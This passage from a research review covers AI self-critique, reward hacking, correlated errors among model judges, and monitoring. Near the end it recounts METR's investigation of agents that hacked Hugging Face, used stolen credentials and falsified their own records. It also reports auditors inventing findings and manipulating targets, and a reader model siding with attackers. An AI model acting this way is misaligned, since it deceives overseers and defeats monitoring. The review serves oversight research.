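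The reward does not have to reach that extreme to cause harm. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that, on any one question, majority voting drives the model's most likely answer towards a probability of 1, whether or not it is right. A reward based on the model's own probabilities has a similar effect. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. In the simplest case, an exact update squares the ratio between any two answers' probabilities:

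$$\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y|x)}{\pi_{t+1}(y'|x)} = \left(\frac{\pi_t(y|x)}{\pi_t(y'|x)}\right)^2$$

If a model assigns one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, the first answer's probability rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. This helps when the more likely answer is right, but otherwise it makes the model confident in a wrong answer, as with the systematic errors in the earlier filtering example.

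Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to find when performance peaks. This brings back an outside check, though one much smaller than a full answer key. A developer without such problems would see only the reward, which looks best after the collapse. Tests of other skills may not reveal the collapse either. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models that had collapsed under majority voting did about as well as before on coding and general knowledge, because they had mainly learned to insert a consistent wrong answer at the end. It proposes using reworded versions of each question to make the reward harder to exploit.

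Success also depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a specialist maths model stayed stable when the reward was majority agreement, and it collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was its own confidence. The other models eventually failed with either reward. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) still described the conditions for successful training without labels as unsettled.

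### Auditors that invented problems

The judge in the failures above approved poor work, but a model trained to find faults can also make the opposite mistake and find fault with good work. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 as an auditor, a model that questions another model over many turns to uncover hidden or dangerous behaviour. An auditor is much like a critic, but it examines a model's behaviour instead of a single answer.

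They first rewarded each investigation separately. In one version, the reward was a score for how concerning the findings were, and the targets were ordinary released models. In another, the reward was yes/no, and the targets had a secret behaviour written into their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Both led to reward hacking. The auditors produced alarming findings that the targets' behaviour did not justify, or reported conclusions they had not established. The auditor rewarded for concerning findings often pressed its target to confess, and the one with the yes/no reward became aggressive and manipulative.

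Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. This reduces the benefit of sounding alarmed, because both investigations concern the same behaviour and the judge can compare their evidence. They also made half of each training batch harmless targets. Without these, false alarms became too common, because training only on harmful targets gives an auditor no incentive to learn when to report nothing.

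The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The auditor also scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. It usually ran controlled experiments, changing one part of a scenario at a time to see how the target responded. It also did well on harder targets whose hidden behaviour came from fine-tuning.

This remedy relies on a kind of answer key, because the researchers had planted the hidden behaviours and knew which targets were harmless. Nobody has that information about a new model. The investigations also remained unrealistic. Their realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, about the same as Opus 4.6's 13.1, but both scores are low if the scale goes up to 100, as the other scores suggest. A target that recognises an artificial test might behave differently in real use.

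### Bringing the expert back

Another way to limit reward hacking is to correct the judge whenever the policy starts to exploit it. Ye and Benton (2026) tested this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* by training Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment research experiments. A copy of each policy graded that policy's work, and a stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert whose time is scarce.

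Training against the policy's own grades improved the work at first, but within a few hundred steps the expert's scores began to fall. Even when the researchers used the expert to find the best stopping point, the improvement was only 8% (stories) and 39% (research plans) of what training directly on the expert's scores achieved.

The remedy was to collect new written feedback from the expert on the policy's latest work and use it to update the grader. Putting the feedback into the grader's prompt, for instance as a rubric, achieved about 35% of the possible gain on both tasks and stopped helping after the first update or so. Fine-tuning the grader on the feedback worked much better. On stories, it achieved about 80% of the possible gain with up to 20 times fewer expert reviews than direct training, and the full gain with 3 times fewer. On research plans, it achieved the full gain with 10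 times fewer.

The expert's written comments were essential. A grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores lasted fewer than 200 steps after each update before the policy exploited it, while a grader trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both. This is some of the best evidence that critiques contain information that a score leaves out, at least when the critic knows more than the grader.

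The savings are relative to training that used around 100,000 expert reviews. For stories, the fine-tuning method that needed the fewest expert reviews still took 3,000 at the start and 1,500 more for each update. Reviewing that many research plans would be a lot of work for human specialists. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and their expert was always a model, whose judgements may be easier for another model to learn than a person's.

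## Measurements of how often models make the same mistakes

Developers often have one model check another, hoping the two have different blind spots. Researchers have tested this mainly by giving many models the same questions and comparing their mistakes.

### The false-agreement formula

Suppose a policy and a critic each judge the same set of false claims. Let $E_1$ be 1 when the policy accepts a claim and 0 when it rejects it, and let $p_1$ be the share of claims it accepts. Define $E_2$ and $p_2$ the same way for the critic. The false-agreement rate, FA, is the share of claims that both accept. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) splits this rate into two parts.

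The product $E_1E_2$ is 1 only when both models accept a claim, so its average is FA. The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is $\text{FA} - p_1p_2$. The correlation $\rho$ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and a variable that equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Putting these together gives

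$$\text{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The term $p_1p_2$ is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance. The rest is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

Say the policy accepts 10% of false claims and the critic accepts 5%. The standard deviations are 0.3 and about 0.218, and their product is about 0.065.

| Correlation between errors | Both accept the false claim | Share of the policy's errors that the critic misses |
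|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 22% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 50% |

With a correlation of 0.26, the critic misses more than four times as many of the policy's errors as you would expect from its 5% error rate. This correlation is realistic, since it is the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models from different families with one of their methods. False agreement requires both models to make the error, so it can't exceed the smaller of their two error rates. With these error rates, that limits the correlation to at most 0.69.

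### How similar different models' errors are

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this by comparing how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance if their errors were independent. Two models that are each 90% accurate would match by chance on 82% of questions ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), while two that are each 50% accurate would match on half. But error consistency counts two different wrong answers as a match, and it doesn't account for how confident each model was.

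Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, address both problems with a measure called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. For each multiple-choice question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. The average over all questions, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each drew at random from its own probabilities. If every question has $m$ options and the models give the right one average probabilities of $a_1$ and $a_2$, the agreement expected by chance and the final measure are

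$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}, \qquad \text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 70% on four-option questions. Chance agreement is $0.49 + 0.09/3$, or 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is 0.12/0.48, or 0.25, whereas independent models would score 0.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, model critics will miss more of the errors that the policy itself misses, while people rely on those critics more because errors are harder to find.

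*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The paper applies it to two public collections of multiple-choice results, one from Hugging Face and one called HELM. The last three rows of the table come from regressions that estimate how much each factor adds to the agreement.

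| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 349 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer, by chance | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same wrong answer, measured | 42.3% | 60% |
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | – |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On HELM, how often two models made the same mistakes depended far more on their accuracy than on whether they shared a developer. Some of the pairs with the most similar mistakes had no obvious connection. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

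These comparisons assume that an independent model would be equally likely to fail on every question. But some questions are harder than others, and that alone produces correlated errors. Suppose two models each get 5% of easy questions and 35% of hard ones wrong, independently within each group. If half the questions are hard, each model has an overall error rate of 20%. Both are wrong on 6.25% of questions, rather than the 4% that multiplying their overall error rates would give.

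In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same two collections, adjusting for question difficulty. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the study with Kim. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by all the models would look like a set of hard questions. They found almost no excess correlation when they included only OpenAI models, but it appeared once they added other developers' models. Difficulty also does not explain the clusters of models in the Hugging Face data, which seemed to follow contributors and model families.

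When both models accept a false claim, the harm to someone relying on the critic is the same whatever the reason. The reason matters more when choosing a remedy, because switching to another developer's model will do little about claims that every model finds hard.

### Similar models as judges and teachers

Goel and colleagues found that judges favour other models that make similar errors, a bias that is not removed by the common precaution of excluding a judge's own answers. They had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions in their own words, and nine judges marked the answers right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model). All nine judges gave higher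 scores to models more like themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65).

Kim and colleagues show how shared errors can produce such a bias. They graded other models using each judge's own answers as the answer key. A wrong answer counted as right if it matched the judge's, so judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the judge's own developer. Judges underrated more accurate models because right answers counted as errors wherever the judge was wrong.

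Similarity may also limit how much one model can teach another. In another experiment by Goel and colleagues, four small models labelled training data for three larger ones on 15 language tasks. The larger models gained more when their errors were less like the small model's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. On test questions that the small model got right but the larger one got wrong even after training on the answer key, the larger model was right 42.2% of the time when trained on the small model's labels instead, so it had learned something that it would not otherwise have used. This may partly explain why weak critics can help stronger policies. The evidence is correlational, because nobody has a reliable way to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

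These studies compare models' answers to the same questions, but Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, come closer to ordinary oversight by having models check solutions that they or other models wrote. They tested 37 models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right. It works like the generation–verification gap, except that the critic may be a different model from the policy.

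Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checking solutions by other model families. Critics accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own. Reasoning training made two families of Qwen models better at checking other families' solutions but reduced the gain from checking their own. The newer reasoning models may have had less to gain because they already checked their work while solving. Qwen3 models did this in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

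This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of using a different family, because a strong model's own solutions contain fewer errors than the weaker models' solutions it also checks, and those errors are probably harder to find. Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than on tests of factual knowledge, where checking an answer takes roughly the same knowledge as giving it. Another model can correct the mayor's birth year in the earlier example only if it knows the year.

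### Shared errors that contradictions reveal

Calculating false agreement requires an answer key, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect part of it without one. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so if two models each accept both, they share an error.

The consistency floor is the share of pairs in which both models accept both the true claim and the false one. False agreement can't be lower than this, because it includes all of these pairs. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they both accept the true claim as well. False agreement is 10% and the floor is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepted only the false claim, which looks the same as a confident right answer.

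Gorbett and colleagues tested how 15 open-weight models judge whether claims are true. The models came from five families and ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets that include simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension and film reviews. The researchers took each model's verdict from the probability that it would answer "Yes" when asked if a claim was true. They also took a verdict from linear probes, which are simple classifiers they trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true.

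Across the four datasets with usable pairs, the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of the false agreement in the models' answers, after a correction for their tendency to say yes. On three of these datasets, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models both accepted was false, but the floor could show only that at least 2% to 11% was. The floor works worst on models that rarely contradict themselves, so training a critic to be consistent could lower it without removing the shared errors.

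False agreement was 9.1% for the probes and 13.3% for the models' answers. Nearly all of this improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy. The chance term in the formula fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

Gorbett and colleagues then compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families:

| | Same family | Different families |
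|---|---|---|
| Correlation, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, first type of probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Correlation, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, second type of probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families reliably lowered the correlation, but false agreement changed by less than a percentage point, and in opposite directions for the two types of probe. One reason is that two families had only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average and could appear only in different-family pairs. Without them, false agreement was 9.8% and 8.9% with one type of probe and 8.4% for both groups with the other. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered much more than whether they came from the same family.

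The main limit of this experiment is that the models judged fixed claims, not each other's answers, with any reasoning mode turned off. A critic usually reads an error the policy has already made, often with an argument for it. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may be more correlated in that situation. Lu and colleagues' results are consistent with this, as are the medical-image tests in which models were especially likely to accept their own wrong answers. Choosing a critic from outside the policy's model family may therefore help more in practice than it did here.

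### Why adding judges helps little

A developer could also ask several models and take a majority vote. If their errors were independent, a majority of nine moderately accurate judges would be right almost every time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. In the main test, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people.

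Kohli calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth. If $k$ judges' errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the variance of their average error is $\sigma^2(1+(k-1)\bar\phi)/k$. For $n$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to $9/4.13$, or about 2.2, independent ones. If more judges were added and the average correlation stayed the same, $n_{\text{eff}}$ would rise toward $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6.

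| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| More sentence pairs | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

When all nine judges agreed in the main test, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges, equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different developers. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to the prediction, apart from one unstable method that did better on one task and worse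 on another.

Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority views. The last task in the table has clearer answers, but the panel was equivalent to only two independent judges there too. Finding the best single judge requires an answer key, so a developer without one might still prefer a panel. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges but still did better than any single judge.

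Agreement among one model's answers is weak evidence of correctness too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) collected results in which GPT-4.1 answered each graduate-level science question 50 times. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Average correlations also don't determine how often every model fails at once. If three models are each wrong half the time and no two models' errors are correlated, all three could be wrong together on anywhere from 0% to 25% of questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of problems in a set of competition maths, about twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs. Any method that selects one of the models' answers can therefore be right on at most 94.8% of those problems. However, the 5.2% is only 17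 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model. A critique that leads to a new answer could exceed this limit, but the critic would have to notice errors on problems that every model got wrong.

### Errors common to every judge

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why a larger panel cannot remove an error that all its judges share. In a simple version of their model, judge $j$ gives an answer the score

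$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

where $q$ is the answer's true quality, $c$ is the error common to all the judges, and $u_j$ is that judge's own error. With $J$ judges whose own errors are independent, the error in the average score has a variance of

$$\text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}$$

If $\text{Var}(c)$ is 0.4 and $\text{Var}(u)$ is 0.6, one judge's error has a variance of 1. With nine judges, the variance falls to 0.47, and adding more judges can never bring it below 0.4.

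*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that small models make similar errors when estimating orders of magnitude. After the researchers subtracted each model's average error on each question, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated, so averaging would remove them. But the average errors had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.67 between models, using measures that limit the effect of extreme values. Models from the same family were not noticeably more correlated than others.

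Disagreement between judges cannot reveal the common error, because $c$ cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. If every judge gives an essay 8 out of 10, the essay may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 6 and every judge overrated it by 2. Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores alone can't separate $q$ from $c$ without an outside check or further assumptions. The outside check also needs to be accurate, because if a developer compares the panel with one stronger but imperfect judge, the stronger judge's mistakes will look like an error common to all the others.

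Optimisation makes the shared error more harmful. A developer who generates $K$ answers and keeps the one with the highest average score tends to pick answers that the whole panel overrates. Afrin and Shihab's upper limit on this overrating is proportional to $\sqrt{\log K}$, so going from 10 answers to 1,000 raises it by about 70%. Training a policy against a panel can have a similar effect, so a correlation measured before training may understate how many of the policy's later errors the critic will miss.

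### Choosing between the remedies

The false-agreement formula allows a rough comparison between a more accurate critic and one that differs more from the policy. In the table below, the policy accepts 10% of false claims, as before. The correlations are the averages from Gorbett and colleagues' first type of probe, and the error rates are invented.

| Critic | Critic's error rate | Correlation | False agreement |
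|---|---|---|---|
| Same family as the policy | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |
| Different family | 5% | 0.26 | 2.2% |
| Different family, less accurate | 8% | 0.26 | 2.9% |
| Same family, more accurate | 2.5% | 0.36 | 1.9% |

In this example, using a critic from a different model family helps, but a modest loss of accuracy cancels the benefit. Halving the critic's error rate helps more, and it caps false agreement at 2.5% even if the policy shares every error the critic makes. This cap matters because more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. For the most capable policy, however, a more accurate critic may not exist.

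A different critic is still worth trying if it is about as accurate. Because pairs of models vary so much, Gorbett and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy and shared error directly on data like those the models will be used on. Panels could also be more useful if their models differed more. Kohli estimates that halving the average correlation between judges to 0.20 would make nine judges equivalent to 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2.

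Consistency checks need few resources and can run without an answer key, but they give only a minimum estimate of shared errors, so a low result doesn't show that two models share few. The checks also need pairs in which exactly one claim is true, and a badly written pair can produce a false alarm. Gorbett and colleagues had some success using the probes' confidence to find errors that are not contradictions. Among claims that both probes accepted, about 10% were false. Among the tenth where the probes were least confident, 23% were false, so a person with limited time could start there. A detector trained on known false agreements did well on familiar datasets, with an AUROC of 0.82, but fell to about 0.65 on new ones.

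An outside check can catch errors that every model accepts. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge 3,241 programs, then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running about a fifth of each program's tests. The panel's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.6%, although the number of effective votes barely changed. All of the gain came from programs on which the judges had split 4–3, because changing one vote can't overturn a larger majority, and 370 of the panel's 569 errors had larger majorities. Using only the tests and ignoring the judges gave 87.6% accuracy.

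Shu's partial test suite could never reject a correct program, because the full suite defined which programs were correct. Other outside checks may lack this advantage. Even so, a reliable outside check loses much of its value when it gets only one vote among many and the other voters tend to be wrong together.

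## Reports from released models and real investigations

A developer's report on a released model can show that a training method works at full scale. But it is weak evidence of how much self-critique contributed, because developers usually change the data, rewards and amount of computation at the same time. Investigations of real incidents are even less controlled, but they reveal failures that nobody thought to test for.

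### A critic for mathematical proofs

In November 2025, DeepSeek published a method for training a model to write proofs and find faults in them without a reference solution. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observe that models trained only on final answers often call a proof valid when it contains an obvious logical flaw. Such a model can't gain much by checking its own proofs.

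The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or missing details) or 0 (fatally flawed). A critic, which the paper calls a verifier, then learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and predict its score. If the experts' score is $s$ and the critic's is $s'$, the reward is

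$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This reward has the weakness that *Critique-RL* and others encountered on math problems with answer keys. A critic could give a flawed proof the right score, invent a fault to justify it, and still earn the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the critic's written analyses too, and trained a second critic, the meta-verifier, on those scores. It checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the critic's score. They multiplied the first critic's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a right score justified by an invented fault earns little or nothing.

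The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's own scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier had also supplied the reward, so some of the rise could come from the critic learning what the meta-verifier rates highly.

### Rewarding honest self-assessment

A policy can use the critic's score as its reward for writing proofs. But when Shao and colleagues asked the policy to write a proof and assess it in one reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. The policy could repair a proof after someone else criticised it, so the weakness was in judging its own work. Khullar and colleagues found the same kind of leniency in their tests of self-attribution bias when a model acted and rated the action in a single reply.

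The remedy was to pay the policy for accurate self-assessment. If $s$ is now the critic's score for the proof, $s'$ the policy's own score and $m$ the meta-verifier's rating of the policy's self-analysis, the reward for a correctly formatted reply is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

The table works out some cases.

| Proof | Policy's own assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Critic finds it sound | Sound, well argued ($m=1$) | 1.00 |
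| Critic finds minor gaps | Admits the gaps ($m=1$) | 0.62 |
| Critic finds minor gaps | Claims it is sound | At most 0.50 |
| Critic finds a fatal flaw | Admits the flaw ($m=1$) | 0.24 |
| Critic finds a fatal flaw | Admits a flaw but invents the details ($m=0$) | 0 |
| Critic finds a fatal flaw | Claims it is sound | 0 |

A policy gets more reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and the most for fixing it before finishing. But this incentive depends on the critic detecting the flaw. Suppose the critic misses a fatal error in a proof, so $s$ is 1. A policy that reports the proof as sound can get a reward of 1.00, while one that correctly reports it as fatally flawed gets 0.76. Training would then teach the policy to make the same mistake as the critic.

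### Labelling harder proofs without people

As the policy improved, its errors became subtler and took experts longer to find. Shao and colleagues noticed that experts worked faster when they could review faults the critic had already suggested, and then automated the review as well:

1. The critic analyses each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault, also several times, and a majority of its checks must confirm the analysis.
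3. If enough confirmed analyses give the proof its lowest score, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis yields a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks.

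Repeating the analysis helps most with faults that the critic finds only occasionally. If one analysis has a 5% chance of finding a fault, 64 independent analyses have a 96% chance. If one has a 0.1% chance, 64 have only about a 6% chance, and if the critic can never detect that kind of fault, repetition does nothing. When every analysis misses the fault, the proof gets a perfect score and enters the critic's next training set as an example of sound work. The meta-verifier can't prevent this because it reviews only reported faults.

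The method is therefore self-evolving in its later rounds, but it started from mathematicians' judgments of both proofs and critiques. This makes it more demanding than SCRIT, where the outside information was a set of solutions, but it can handle problems that nobody has solved.

### Competition results from November 2025

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, or 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight analyses, preferably ones that had found faults, and wrote a new proof from each pair. This continued for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts graded the winning proofs:

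| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 out of 120 on that Putnam exam, where the best human score was 90. For every problem it fully solved, its proof had passed all 64 of its own checks. On the others, it usually identified real faults in its proofs. This is good evidence that the model doesn't approve its own proofs indiscriminately, because people outside the training loop graded them. But 24 problems are too few to estimate how often a false proof would pass all 64 checks.

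DeepSeek's experts also graded the model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. The model did better than Google DeepMind's Deep Think (IMO Gold) on the 30 basic problems and was competitive with it on the 30 advanced ones.

Two other tests were marked by DeepSeek's own critic, which the model had been trained to satisfy. In one, the model outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league. In the other, its proofs of olympiad shortlist problems scored higher as it went from one attempt to as many as eight, reading its previous proof and self-analysis before each new attempt.

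More rounds also mean more attempts. *Reward Engine* (2026) points out that prompting a model again can by itself account for gains that researchers attribute to critique. Neither the comparison between one round and eight nor the competition scores can separate the effect of critique from that of extra attempts, because neither includes direct refinement as a control.

### Kimi K2's self-critique reward

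Moonshot's July 2025 report *Kimi K2* describes a general-purpose model that judges its own answers on tasks with no answer key. The website for Moonshot's assistant, Kimi, gives writing a research report as an example of such a task.

Moonshot first fine-tuned K2 on a mixture of public and in-house preference data to give it some skill as a judge. During reinforcement learning, K2 answers a prompt several times, then acts as the critic and ranks the answers by comparing them in pairs. The policy learns from this ranking, so the method, though called "self-critique", doesn't require the critic to write useful criticism.

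Three kinds of rubric guide the comparisons. Core rubrics cover the values Moonshot wants in an assistant, prescriptive rubrics aim to prevent reward hacking, and staff write rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. According to a DigitalOcean tutorial, the core values include clarity and conversational fluency, while the prescriptive rules forbid justifying the answer or opening with praise. Both rules target text that could raise a judge's rating without improving the answer. K2 can weigh most rubrics against its own judgment of quality, so the rubrics don't fully determine the ranking.

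Moonshot keeps the critic from drifting by continually updating it during training, using the results of the policy's attempts at tasks with checkable answers. Because the attempts are on-policy, the critic learns from the policy's current mistakes, which should limit the staleness that Li and colleagues described.

The design assumes that learning to judge a proof or a program also makes a model better at judging a story. This might be true if the critic learns to read carefully and distrust confident claims. But it can't learn from objective results whether an ending is moving, and it could become excellent at mathematics while still rewarding flattery in an essay. SCRIT's uneven results in science suggest that transfer is uncertain even between subjects with right answers.

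The checkable tasks are also a less reliable basis for training the critic than they sound. K2's training uses known answers and test suites for mathematics and code, but another model judges some instruction-following tasks, the safety tasks, and whether the source text supports a claim. Moonshot added a separate check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. To the extent that the critic trains on model-judged tasks, it learns from other models' judgements, including any blind spots.

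*Kimi K2* credits the approach with improvements in creative writing, complex reasoning and understanding what users want. The released model's scores reflect all of its training, including the use of over 20,000 synthetic tools to practise agent tasks, so they show that a strong model can be trained with a self-judging reward, but not how much the reward contributed. *Kimi K2.5*, published in February 2026, introduces further changes, emphasising joint training on text and images and a system that splits a task among parallel agents.

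### Reading the records of other models

By 2026, developers were also using language models to examine what other models had done. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 2 December 2026, calls it typical for one frontier agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. This resembles critiquing an answer, but the monitor may have to review a record of several million tokens, and the faults in it may be deliberate.

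Anthropic tested part of its own process in January 2026. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The three models had not been trained to hide what they were doing. As in Rosu and Wang's training of auditors, the researchers knew the right answers because they had planted the behaviour. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the test doesn't show how well the agent would do without the person.

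Published figures on routine monitoring are harder to interpret. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examines systems that review the records of companies' internal agents. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged record before a person sees it. For example, if the monitor flagged 90% of attacks and the filters kept 60% of those (invented figures), people would see only 54% of attacks. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every record that employees had independently flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge how well either company's monitoring works overall.

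### AI readers in METR's investigation

An investigation of a July 2026 attack gives a much more detailed account of AI readers at work. OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a Redwood Research researcher to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, explains how the team worked.

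The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, often by managing teams of other agents. They searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour and rated each example from 1 to 5 for importance. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, and the AI readers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

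Some of their errors were ordinary lapses. One reader missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed that agents had falsified parts of their own records, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. The investigators discovered this in follow-up work and ordered a dedicated search, which found at least 96 successful cases.

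METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI reader to review the case, it made the account worse by suggesting that the first summary may have been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the change.

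GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. It ran about 5% of the attacking agents, and an internal OpenAI research model ran nearly all the rest. The investigators saw no specific sign that a reader had lied, but they could not rule it out and were not confident they would have noticed. It is also unclear whether a different company's model would have been less sympathetic, since no other model read the same records.

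### How the investigators checked their readers

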